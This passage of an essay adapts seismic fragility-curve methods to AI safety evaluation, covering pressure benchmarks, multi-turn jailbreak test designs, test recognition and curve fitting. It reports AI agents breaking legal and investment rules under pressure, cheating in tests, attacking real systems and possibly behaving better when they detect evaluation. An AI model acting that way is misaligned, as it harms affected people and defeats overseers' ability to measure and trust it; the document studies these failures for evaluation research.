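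Task length alone can also make agents less reliable. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) extended a travel-planning test to more than fifty steps without adding urgent messages, and the models satisfied fewer of the constraints. But in *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) found no such decline over repeated rounds. Their agents chose memes to post in a simulated market, and under high pressure they had to reach a financial target to stay in it. High pressure raised the share of harmful choices by an average of 14.83 percentage points across ten models. The increase appeared in the first round, and the rate showed no clear trend afterwards.

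Testers could separate pressure from elapsed time by running each level as its own stripe, with a fresh agent for every trial. An easier control would keep the long episodes but replace the pressure messages with neutral ones, which the PropensityBench scenarios already include. This would also show how much repeated asking matters. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the levels it faced, and each time the test sent it the next message.

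The benchmark's "resilience" score can also mislead, because it is the average level at which a model fails, counting only the tasks where it does fail. GPT-4o has the highest score, 5.8, compared with 2.5 for o3, even though GPT-4o fails more than four times as often. Survival analysis avoids this problem because it also counts the tasks where the model never fails.

### Variables off the axis

In PropensityBench, a tool's name can matter more than the pressure. PropensityBench gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names, so that a tool for forcing "privilege escalation", for example, appeared to enable "direct log access". The tools did the same things as before, and the instructions gave the same warnings. Under full pressure, the new names raised o4-mini's failure rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, an increase of 43.5 percentage points. With the original names, the full series of pressure messages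 had added only 8 points. Before the first pressure message, o4-mini already used the renamed tools on about 33% of tasks, twice its rate under full pressure with the original names.

Tool names mattered more than pressure for four of the twelve models: o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 2.5 32B. Three of these have the lowest failure rates in the benchmark's default version, so the models that look safest there depend most on how the tools are named. A single fragility curve for o4-mini would be accurate for only one style of tool name, so a report should give at least two curves, one for each style.

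The kind of pressure is another omitted variable. Averaged over all the models, the six kinds give similar final rates, from 42.8% for power-seeking to 49.0% for financial pressure. GPT-4o's rates vary more, from 35.7% under threats to its own survival to 55.2% under weaker oversight. The message number is therefore not sufficient by the usual test for an intensity measure.

Access to tools can also change the result. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B never wrote unsafe advice when it could only answer in text. With tools, the same model made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of baseline scenarios, 85% of scenarios with ambiguous instructions, and 82% of scenarios with complex tasks. The text and tool rates measure different things, but a curve based only on text would have shown no failures at any level.

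### Abrupt responses

Some agents follow a rule until they can no longer reach their target without breaking it. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran eight models for 30 periods in simulated economies and made the performance target harder every ten periods. In one simulation, the agent set wages and had to keep labour costs down. The final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan. In another, the agent managed investments under a limit on how much it could put into a single asset.

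No model broke either rule in the first phase, and none broke the wage rule in the second. The table gives the violation rates in the remaining phases.

| Model | Investment limit, phase 2 | Investment limit, phase 3 | Minimum wage, phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
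| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |

In matched runs where the target never changed, every model kept to both rules for all 30 periods. This control, which PropensityBench's results lack, rules out the length of the run as the cause of the violations. It also shows that the agents could do the job within the rules when the target allowed it.

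Ling and colleagues point out that the abruptness comes partly from their design, because the target moves in steps. An agent that responded gradually to a slowly rising target could still look abrupt in this test. Only one wage target was below the legal floor, so the abruptness could come from either a very small dispersion or a coarse choice of levels.

The wage simulation suggests using a better horizontal axis, the distance between the target and what the agent can achieve lawfully. At 2,200 yuan, the target is 5.2% below the legal minimum. Testers could set targets 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% below the minimum, plus a few just above it as a check. This shortfall is a true quantity that testers can fix in advance. PropensityBench also blocks the lawful route, because its safe tool never works, but it does so equally at every pressure level, so this can't explain the rise. The UK AI Security Institute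 (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model in one analysis sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. It describes a stark case in a task that was accidentally impossible to solve.

Averaging across models can hide abrupt responses. In the last phase of the wage simulation, the mean violation rate was 43.8%, but Qwen3-Max broke the rule every time and three models never did. If each model had a sharp threshold at a different shortfall, the pooled curve would rise smoothly even though each model's own curve would jump.

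Tests that ask outright for a violation may also miss these failures. In a separate set of single decisions, all eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the investment limit, but two of them exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time when given only a target for returns.

### Falling responses

A lognormal fragility curve always rises with intensity, but some kinds of pressure make models follow the rules more closely. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) compared models with people in 1,200 business scenarios. Each scenario has a company rule that conflicts with a business goal, and the participant can comply, deviate or pass the decision to a superior. The scenarios come in six versions, one without pressure and five that each add a different kind of pressure.

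People broke the rule in 10.9% of decisions without pressure, 20.1% when breaking it would earn them a bonus or promotion, and 33.4% when colleagues or executives encouraged it. Models, in contrast, broke rules less often when offered a personal reward. With a reward on offer, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke them in 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. The rates for Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 also fell, from about 70% without pressure.

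Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to avoid self-serving behavior. In one explanation, for example, GPT-4.1 acknowledged the reward but rejected it, citing the risk to the organization. In the meme market, however, pressure to stay in the game raised the share of harmful choices for all ten models. When Sakib and colleagues had three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, harmful choices rose by another 9.1 points. A personal stake may therefore have restrained these models, even though the threat of elimination increased harmful choices.

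GAIN's five kinds of pressure are unordered categories, so they can't be placed along an axis. The share of deviations is also not a failure rate, because deviating is not always wrong when the company rules are deliberately imperfect and people agreed only slightly on what to do.

If a graded version of such a test showed a falling rate, the lognormal formula would not fit, because a falling curve would require a negative dispersion, β. Software that restricts β to positive values would return an almost flat curve. Mixing kinds of pressure can also produce a flat curve. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 40% in half the scenarios and falls from 40% to 10% in the other half, the average is 25% at both ends. Testers should plot each kind of pressure separately before fitting a curve. A response that rises and then falls needs a different form of curve.

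### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Researchers have graded such shifts for image classifiers since at least 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich published *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity each. Plotting a classifier's error rate against severity gives something close to a fragility curve, except that it starts at the error rate on unaltered photographs instead of at zero.

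The five levels are ordered, but level 3 of fog has no defined relation to level 3 of blur. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a classifier's errors over the five levels and divided by the total for an older network, AlexNet. This put the corruptions on a common scale but reduced each curve to one number.

Tests of language models often have even fewer levels. Renaming the tools in PropensityBench is a shift with two settings, as is the change from text to tools in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance*. Jiang and Tang added random faults to tool responses, and the models then met fewer constraints. Testers could easily grade this shift by making 5%, 10% or 20% of tool calls fail. The fault rate is an actual quantity, and companies can estimate it from their own logs.

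A general measure would let testers compare faulty tools with, say, unfamiliar languages. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the reference model gave to token i. A 2024 threat model for jailbreaks uses perplexity under a simple word-sequence model to judge how natural an attack looks. But text with high perplexity is not necessarily hard for a model to handle safely. A reference model trained on English gives much higher perplexity to a harmless invoice in Finnish than to a plainly worded request for help with fraud.

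Another approach is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and the best possible classifier is right with probability a, the total variation distance between the two distributions is

d = 2a − 1

The distance d is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right. It is the share of test inputs that a tester would have to replace to reproduce the real distribution. If a model's chance of failure depends only on the input, its failure rates in testing and in use can therefore differ by at most d. For example, if a model fails on 2% of test inputs and the best classifier is right 60% of the time, d is 0.2 and the failure rate in use is at most 22%. A real classifier may miss differences that a better one would find, so the true limit could be higher.

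Total variation works poorly as a horizontal axis because it equals 1 whenever two sets of inputs don't overlap. Requests in two different languages can therefore be at the maximum distance, however similar their meaning. Two shifts at the same distance can also affect a model very differently, since one might change the formatting and the other remove the warnings. There is no agreed distance measure for language models that solves these problems. For now, testers can draw a separate curve for each specific shift, using natural units such as the rate of tool faults.

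### When the model recognizes the test

Differences between a test and real use can also help a model recognize the test, and strong pressure may make this easier. At the top of PropensityBench's scale, senior executives write about a crisis with only minutes left while the only permitted tool keeps failing, which rarely happens in an ordinary office. If models behave better when they detect signs of a test, the measured curve will be too low where the pressure is greatest.

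Let r(x) be the probability that the model recognizes the test at intensity x. The measured failure rate is

P(x) = r(x) · P_recognized(x) + [1 − r(x)] · P_unrecognized(x)

In this invented example, the failure rate for models that do not recognize the test rises throughout:

| Pressure | Recognizes the test | Fails if it does not | Fails if it does | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
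| Low | 5% | 5% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 5% | 19% |
| High | 80% | 60% | 5% | 16% |

As pressure rises from medium to high, the measured failure rate falls, so the model appears to become slightly safer. In real use, where the model has no test to recognize, its failure rate would more than double.

Believing it is in a test can also raise a model's failure rate. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. An agent that thinks its targets are fictional may do things it would avoid if it knew they were real, so a curve measured in an obvious simulation could overstate the failure rate in real use.

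Evidence from another incident is mixed. In a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. UK AISI was not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may come from recognizing the test.

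Testers can check what a model writes for signs that it recognizes a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) has a judge grade these signs on a scale that starts at 1 for none. Any explicit mention of a test or an artificial scenario, however tentative, scores at least 4 and counts as awareness. Vague remarks that something feels strange score lower and do not count. Reporting the share of responses that count as awareness at each level of pressure would show whether recognition rises with pressure. But the rubric can't detect a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

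Dropping the trials in which the model mentions a test is an unsafe correction, because the remaining scenarios may be easier or less tempting, and the model may have recognized some of them as tests without saying so. A better experiment holds the pressure fixed and varies the clues that the scenario is a test, for instance by running the same task with realistic and with obviously artificial company records. If the failure rate changes, testers know the direction of the bias at that level of pressure, and they can repeat the comparison at other levels.

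They can also make the test harder to recognize. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. When asked directly, the models could tell evaluation from real deployment, but they could not reliably tell records produced by the team's custom-built setup apart from real deployment data. By the classifier test above, the distance was small as judged by these models, though a more capable model might find clues they missed.

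Tests are harder to make realistic at higher levels of pressure, because real crises are rare and testers have few records to copy. UK AISI lists both realism and the measurement of evaluation awareness as work still to do. It also warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model could pass a perfectly realistic test at every level of pressure if the test never offered a good enough opportunity for sabotage.

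## Running the trials and fitting the curve

Earthquake engineers collect failure data in two ways. They can gradually strengthen one simulated earthquake until the building collapses, or choose a few intensities and simulate many different earthquakes at each. AI testers face the same choice, which affects what their results mean, how much the testing costs and how to fit a curve to the results.

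### Escalation and stripes

Engineers call escalation incremental dynamic analysis. Vamvatsikos and Cornell (2002), in *Incremental Dynamic Analysis*, brought several versions of the method under one set of terms. Each recording, scaled up step by step, gives one capacity c. With n recordings, the estimates are

ln θ = (1/n) Σ ln cᵢ and β = √[ Σ (ln cᵢ − ln θ)² / (n − 1) ]

In *Seismic Fragility Assessment and Performance Evaluation of Structures*, Sfahani and Kusz (2020) say escalation is still the main technique for producing fragility curves, but they criticize its heavy use of resources and its rules for detecting collapse.

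The alternative is multiple-stripe analysis, in which the engineer fixes a few intensities and can use a different set of recordings at each. *Alternative non-linear demand estimation methods for probability-based seismic assessments* (Jalayer and Cornell, 2009) presents the method as suitable for a wide range of intensities. The results at one intensity, called a stripe, show what share of the recordings caused collapse, but not the lowest intensity at which any one recording would cause it.

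In an escalating AI test, the tester takes one harmful request and strengthens the attack until the model fails or the test reaches a limit. Sehwag and colleagues' tests are escalating because the pressure messages accumulate within one episode. *Time-To-Inconsistency* also escalates, challenging a model's correct answer up to eight times. In a striped test, the tester fixes the attack levels and draws new requests for each level.

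*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of jailbreak conversations, comes close to a striped design, with a separate set for each length from two to six turns. But each set has its own harmful requests, so differences between sets could come from the requests rather than the number of turns. To account for this, *MultiBreak* compares each set with single-turn attacks based on the same requests. A tester who wants a fragility curve can randomly assign requests from one pool to the levels.

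The attacker's other resources should also stay the same from stripe to stripe. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn attacker decides when to retry, change direction and stop, and that a higher success rate may just reflect a larger search budget. If the attacker is allowed more restarts in the longest conversations, the number of turns is no longer the only thing that changes.

In an invented example that uses stripes, a tester draws 240 harmful requests from one pool and assigns 60 to each of four conversation lengths. The tester gives the attacking model the number of turns in advance, and every conversation runs to its full length. The target model fails if it gives usable harmful help at any point.

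| Turns | Requests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| 8 | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| 16 | 60 | 45 | 75% |

### Scaled-up attacks and strong attacks

Critics of escalation object that scaling up a recording of a weak earthquake does not reproduce a strong one. *Assessment of the Probability of Collapse of Structures During Earthquakes* (Miranda, Eads and colleagues, 2017) compared two groups of 30 recordings, all scaled to the same intensity. One group needed little scaling, while the other needed scaling by an average factor of ten. In a simple model of a stiff structure, 43% of the lightly scaled recordings caused collapse, compared with 77% of the heavily scaled ones. For a more flexible structure, the figures were 0% and 17%. An engineer who relied on the heavily scaled recordings would therefore have overestimated the probability of collapse.

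Baker (2007), in *Measuring Bias in Structural Response Caused by Ground Motion Scaling*, traces the problem to how engineers measure intensity. Spectral acceleration describes the shaking at one rate of sway. When an unscaled motion has an extreme value at that rate, the value is usually a peak, and the shaking at other rates is less extreme. A weak motion scaled up to the same spectral acceleration often lacks this peak, so it shakes the building harder at the other rates.

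Baker also proposed a simple check for whether the scaling factor affects the results. He scaled 40 recordings to the same intensity, simulated their effect on a seven-storey concrete building, and plotted the building's sideways movement against the scaling factor. Arbitrarily chosen recordings showed a clear trend at nearly all of the six intensities he tried, while recordings chosen to match the profile of naturally strong shaking showed no significant trend at any of them.

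Engineers disagree about whether careful selection is enough to prevent bias. Miranda and colleagues found similar bias even when they chose recordings by a related method, and *Bias assessment in Incremental Dynamic Analysis due to record scaling* (2014) also found that scaling biases the results. But Tsalouchidis and Adam (2022), in *Amplitude scaling of ground motions as a potential source of bias*, ran about 3.4 million simulations with more than 17,000 recordings and detected no bias. They consider scaling safe if the recordings match the target earthquake in several respects. None of these results supports scaling up recordings without regard to their profile.

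In AI testing, the equivalent mistake is to extend a weak attack and treat it as a strong one. An attacker who planned for four turns and then received twelve more may spend them rewording a refused request, whereas one who planned for sixteen might open differently. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people using several turns succeeded on more than 70% of the requests in a benchmark, while strong defences kept automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. Extending the automated attacks might never have revealed how vulnerable those defences were to people. Scaling up attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it is, the opposite of the bias that Miranda and colleagues found for buildings.

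Escalation can also make a model look weaker, because language models answer partly at random and each step gives the model another chance to fail. Suppose the tester restarts the conversation at each length in the example, and every outcome is random, with the failure rates in the table. The share of requests that have failed at least once is then 3% after the 2-turn attempt, 18% after the 4-turn attempt, 55% after the 8-turn attempt and 89% after the 16-turn attempt. A curve fitted to these figures has a median capacity of about 7 turns, compared with about 9 for the stripes. The two designs would agree if the request alone decided the outcome, and real models fall somewhere between that case and pure chance.

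If the attacker continues one conversation instead of restarting, the chance of failure can depend on how the conversation unfolds as well as on its length. *Time-To-Inconsistency* found that abrupt jumps in meaning from one prompt to the next sharply shortened the time to the first inconsistent answer. Conversations with more total drift in meaning stayed consistent for longer, which the paper's authors interpret as adaptation. That interpretation is doubtful because total drift can only grow with each turn, so longer conversations tend to accumulate more of it whatever its effect on consistency.

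AI testers can adapt Baker's check by comparing attacks planned for a given length with shorter attacks extended to that length. In the example, the model failed in 45 of 60 conversations planned for 16 turns (75%). Suppose the tester also runs 60 attacks planned for 4 turns, extends them to 16, and finds 33 failures (55%). The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5 points, so it is fairly strong evidence that extending short attacks would underestimate the danger of attacks planned to be long.

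### Baker's comparison of the two designs

To compare the precision of the two designs, Baker assumed a building whose fragility curve has θ = 1 and β = 0.4, generated random results from that curve, and re-estimated the curve from them. He repeated this 1,000 times for each design. The table gives the coefficient of variation of the estimates, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The last column gives it for the yearly rate of collapse at a site in Los Angeles.

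| Design | Simulated analyses | θ | β | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation, 20 recordings | 227 | 9% | 16% | 29% |
| Escalation, stopped once half have caused collapse | 184 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| Stripes, 45 recordings at each of 3 levels | 135 | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Stripes, 30 recordings at each of 3 levels | 90 | 8% | 26% | 27% |
| Stripes, 45 recordings at each of 2 levels | 90 | 7% | 40% | 33% |

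Stripes estimated θ and the collapse rate more precisely with 135 analyses than escalation did with 227. Baker writes that stripes had the lowest variation on every measure, but in his figures escalation had lower variation for β, at 16% compared with 20%.

Escalation gains so little from its 227 analyses because they produce only 20 capacities, an average of about eleven analyses per capacity. With n = 20 and β = 0.4, the standard error of ln θ is β/√n, or 9%, and the relative standard error of β is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 16%. Both values match Baker's simulations.

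A single pass-or-fail trial at the median capacity gives 2/π, or about 64%, as much information about θ as knowing the capacity exactly. For β, a trial gives at most about 30%, at intensities where about 6% or 94% of trials fail. Baker's three stripes were at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 times the median, which suits estimating the collapse rate better than estimating β. By the usual large-sample formulas, 45 analyses at each of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8 times the median would estimate θ to about 5% and β to about 14%, so stripes would estimate both more precisely than escalation.

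Stripes were also more efficient than escalation on a more detailed building model. In *Improved Estimation of Collapse Risk for Structures in Seismic Regions*, Eads, Miranda and colleagues (2012) tested both designs on a model of a four-storey steel office building. Escalation took 450 analyses to estimate the yearly collapse rate with a 50% margin of error, while two stripes took 300 analyses to reach a 35% margin.

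### Where to place the levels

A trial whose outcome is nearly certain gives little information about the median capacity, so trials meant to estimate θ belong near the middle of the curve. But you can't tell how steep the curve is from trials at a single intensity, so estimating β requires levels further apart. Baker searched for the levels that gave the most precise estimate of each quantity. The table shows the probability of failure at the lowest and highest levels he found.

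| Quantity to estimate | With three levels | With two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Median capacity θ | 20% and 70% | 20% and 70% |
| Dispersion β | 20% and 96% | 10% and 90% |
| Yearly collapse rate, Los Angeles | 2% and 40% | 10% and 70% |

The collapse rate depends mostly on the lower part of the curve, because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. In the study by Eads and colleagues, 73% of the collapse rate came from intensities below the median capacity. But when a design tests only two intensities, choosing a very low one is risky. If it produces no failures, many different curves fit the data equally well.

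These recommendations are circular, since the tester needs the curve to choose the levels. Eads and colleagues solve this by starting with a guessed curve and updating it as they test. They first calculate how much each intensity would contribute to the yearly collapse rate. They then run one stripe at a fairly high intensity, chosen so that 90% of the predicted rate comes from lower intensities, and use the result to update the curve. They run a second stripe at the intensity below which 35% of the updated rate lies. Miranda and colleagues later lowered the 90% to 70% and recommended running two to two and a half times as many trials at the lower intensity as at the higher one.

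The studies differ on how many levels to use. Miranda and colleagues estimated the collapse rate slightly more precisely with 30 analyses at each of two levels than with 20 at each of three. In Baker's comparison, three levels did better for the same total of 90 analyses, particularly for β. The results depend on where the levels are, and an AI tester usually knows less about the curve beforehand than an engineer does. Three or more levels are safer, because one can turn out to be uninformative without ruining the estimate.

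For a new model, a tester could begin with about ten requests at each of several widely spaced levels, then put most of the remaining trials where they are most useful. The final fit should include the early trials, as long as the tester changed only the levels. On the page *Fragility function fitting*, Baker offers a script that testers can use before running any trials to estimate how precise a plan's results would be.

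The number of turns required can also affect which conversation lengths the tester chooses. In the example, about 94% of conversations would fail at 33 turns, so a stripe at 32 turns would help estimate β. Spreading the same 240 requests over five lengths instead of four would reduce the standard error of β from 0.099 to 0.086, but it would raise the total number of turns from 1,800 to 2,976. Using those turns for 99 requests at each of the original four lengths would reduce the standard error to 0.077.

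### Finding the most likely curve

Fitting the curve means choosing θ and β. *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations* (2017) found that the accuracy of lognormal curves depends most of all on how engineers estimate these two numbers. The right method depends on the data, so Porter, Kennedy and Bachman, in *Creating Fragility Functions for Performance-Based Earthquake Engineering*, give separate procedures for tests that measure the exact load at failure and tests that record only whether each specimen failed at a known load.

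Stripes give the latter kind of data, and Baker fits them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose a stripe has n independent trials, each with probability p of failure. The probability of exactly z failures in a particular order is pᶻ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶻ. The failures can fall among the trials in C(n, z) different orders, where C(n, z) is the number of ways to choose z things from n. The probability of z failures in any order is therefore

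P(z failures) = C(n, z) pᶻ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶻ

This is the binomial distribution. If p is 3.2% at two turns, for example, the probability of exactly 2 failures in 60 conversations is about 27%.

A fragility curve supplies a value of p for each stripe. For the stripe at intensity xⱼ, it is

pⱼ = Φ( ln(xⱼ/θ) / β )

The stripes are independent, so the probability of all the results together is the product of the binomial probabilities. This product, as a function of θ and β, is the likelihood L. Its logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute and has its maximum at the same θ and β:

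ln L = Σ [ zⱼ ln pⱼ + (nⱼ − zⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ) ] + constant

The constant comes from the C(n, z) terms, which do not depend on the curve. A spreadsheet can find the maximum by trying different values of θ and β. In the example, the maximum is at θ = 9.1 turns and β = 0.82. The table compares this curve with the data.

| Turns | ln(x/θ)/β | Fitted probability | Expected failures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
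| 2 | −1.85 | 3.2% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 15.8% | 9.5 | 9 |
| 8 | −0.16 | 43.8% | 26.3 | 27 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 75.4% | 45.3 | 45 |

Under this curve, the probability of exactly these four counts is about 1 in 2,200. Any exact set of counts is improbable, so this figure is useful only for comparing curves. A curve with θ = 8 and β = 0.8 makes the counts 3.6 times less probable than the best curve does. Raising the best curve's θ to 12 while leaving β at 0.82 makes them about 380 times less probable.

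Ordinary statistical software can also do this fit with a probit regression on ln x, which finds the straight line Φ⁻¹(p) = a + b ln x by maximum likelihood. As in the test for a sufficient scale, b is 1/β and a is −ln θ/β, so the two methods find the same curve. In the example, the software would return a = −2.70 and b = 1.22, which give β = 1/b = 0.82 and θ = e^(−a/b) = 9.1. A tester who prefers another shape of curve can replace Φ with its formula and use the same likelihood.

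### Standard errors

The standard errors depend on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its maximum. Let uⱼ be ln(xⱼ/θ)/β, the position of stripe j on the bell curve, and let φ(u) be the height of the bell curve at u. Each stripe then has a weight

wⱼ = nⱼ φ(uⱼ)² / [ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ]

The weight measures how much the stripe reveals about the height of the curve at that point. In the example, the weights are 10, 26, 38 and 32. Let W be their total, ū the weighted mean of the positions, and S the weighted sum of squared distances from that mean, Σ wⱼ(uⱼ − ū)². The standard errors are

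SE(ln θ) = β √( 1/W + ū²/S ) and SE(β) = β / √S

Here W is 106, ū is −0.27 and S is 69. The standard error of ln θ is therefore 0.084, or about 0.76 turns, and the standard error of β is 0.10. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 7.7 to 10.7 turns for θ and 0.63 to 1.01 for β. Even 240 conversations give only a rough estimate of the curve's steepness.

Widely spaced levels also make the estimate of β more precise. Moving stripes apart increases their squared distances from the mean, and therefore S, until the stripes are so far out that their weights become negligible. All these figures assume independent trials, so the true uncertainty is larger if several requests are near copies of each other.

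### Trials that stop before failure

An escalating test needs a different likelihood because it reveals the level at which each attack succeeded. If a conversation reaches the 16-turn limit without a failure, its capacity is above 16 but its exact value is unknown, and the trial is called right-censored. Censoring is common in AI tests. For example, in the held-out data of *Time-To-Inconsistency*, 52 of 140 conversations were still consistent after eight challenges.

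Each finished trial contributes the probability density of a capacity at the level where it failed, and each censored trial contributes the probability of a capacity above the limit. If m trials fail at levels cᵢ and the other n − m reach the limit L, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

Σ ln[ (1/β) φ( ln(cᵢ/θ)/β ) ] + (n − m) ln[ 1 − Φ( ln(L/θ)/β ) ]

The sum runs over the m failures. Baker's printed formula omits the factor 1/β. An implementation needs it, because without it, maximising the likelihood makes the dispersion grow without limit.

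Sometimes the tester knows only the interval in which a failure occurred. If an attack fails at 4 turns and succeeds at 8, the trial contributes the fitted probability that the capacity lies between 4 and 8 turns, which is the height of the curve at 8 minus its height at 4.

Dropping the censored trials, or counting them as failures at the turn limit, makes the model look weaker than it is and the fitted curve too steep. Suppose the true curve has θ = 9.1 turns and β = 0.82, and the test stops at 16 turns, so that about a quarter of the trials are censored. Dropping those trials and fitting the curve to the mean and standard deviation of the remaining trials' log turn counts gives about 6.5 turns for θ and 0.60 for β. Counting them as failures at 16 turns gives about 8.1 turns and 0.65.

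*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text, uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that accounts for censoring without assuming a shape for the curve. A dialogue fails at the first turn where its safety score drops below a threshold, and dialogues that stay safe for ten turns are censored. The estimated probability of surviving beyond turn t is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

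where dᵢ is the number of failures at turn i, nᵢ is the number of dialogues still running just before it, and the product covers every turn up to t. If all the dialogues stop at the same limit, this equals the share still safe after turn t. The estimator becomes useful when some trials end early for unrelated reasons, such as a server error.

Neither method is reliable if the reason for stopping is related to the risk of failure. Many automated attackers abandon a conversation that seems unlikely to succeed. The model would probably have taken longest to fail in these conversations, but the likelihood treats them as typical of all the conversations that had survived to that point. The fitted curve would then be too high. A tester can prevent this by making the attacker continue to the limit.

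Censored trials can make escalation more efficient than stripes for some AI tests, the opposite of Baker's result. An engineer has to run a new simulation at each step, but a conversation that reaches turn 16 has already passed through every shorter length, so the tester doesn't have to run those lengths separately. If capacities follow the curve in the example, a conversation that stops at its first failure or at 16 turns lasts 10 turns on average, so the 1,800 turns used by the stripes would be enough for 180 escalating conversations. These would reduce the standard error of θ from 8.4% to about 6.4% and that of β from 12% to about 6.4%. Part of the improvement comes from stopping at the first failure, which a striped test could also do. The comparison also assumes that stretching a short attack works as well as planning a long one. If the check with planned and stretched conversations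 shows a difference of 20 percentage points, the extra precision doesn't help, because the test is estimating the wrong curve.

### Why least squares misleads

A tester might instead plot the four failure rates and choose the curve with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. This least-squares method gives the same weight to a gap of 10 percentage points anywhere on the curve. But if the true failure rate is 10%, the probability of no failures in 60 trials is only 0.2%, while if the true rate is 60%, the probability of 30 or fewer failures is about 7%. A 10-point gap is therefore much stronger evidence against a curve that predicts 10% in the first case than against one that predicts 60% in the second.

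In the example, the observed rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points at two turns and 6 points at eight turns. Least squares weights every point equally, so it gives the more precise results at the low end too little influence. Both methods still give almost the same answer here because the invented data follow a lognormal curve closely.

The two methods produce different curves when the data fit less well. The table shows the curve each would produce if the model had failed in 36 of the 60 longest conversations instead of 45.

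| Method | θ | β | Fitted rate at 1 turn | Fitted rate at 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 11.0 | 1.01 | 0.9% | 4.6% |
| Least squares | 10.9 | 1.09 | 1.4% | 6.0% |

Least squares fits the observed 3.3% failure rate at two turns less closely because it fits the less precise results at eight and sixteen turns more closely. The two fits have almost identical median capacities, but least squares predicts a failure rate about 50% higher for a single turn. Baker saw the same pattern with simulated collapses, where least squares predicted too many failures at low intensities.

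Another method converts each failure rate to Φ⁻¹(p) and fits an ordinary regression line to the converted points. It has the opposite fault of giving the sparse results at the ends too much influence. One more failure at two turns would move the converted point by 0.19, while one more at eight turns would move it by only 0.04. A stripe with no failures has no finite value, so the tester must drop it or alter the count. Baker found that this method also gives biased estimates and recommends against both methods. Probit regression uses the same straight line but works from the counts, so it weights each stripe correctly and needs no adjustment for a stripe without failures.

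## Checking the curve for dependent trials, wrong shapes and sparse tails

The worked fit above gave a median capacity of 9.1 turns, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 10.7. That interval is right only if the 240 conversations were independent and the true curve is lognormal. AI tests often break both assumptions, and the fitting software gives no warning when they do.

### Repeated trials of one request

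Testers often send each request several times. Repeats of one request tend to end the same way, so five of them give less information than single trials of five different requests. The intraclass correlation ρ (rho) measures how much the repeats resemble each other:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance in failure probability between requests, and σ_w² is the variance of the outcome within one request. The correlation is 0 if every request is equally likely to fail, and 1 if each request either always fails or never does. With m repeats per request, the loss of information is

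design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. Suppose a tester sends 60 requests five times each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 300 trials give as much information as 100 independent trials. At a failure rate of 50%, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for 300 independent trials.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents on two benchmarks, usually 64 times per question, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. Their benchmarks measured skill, so correlations in safety tests may differ. The table shows the effective sample size of 300 trials for correlations in that range.

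| Design | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 requests, once each | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 60 requests, 5 times each | 136 | 100 | 74 |
| 12 requests, 25 times each | 37 | 23 | 15 |

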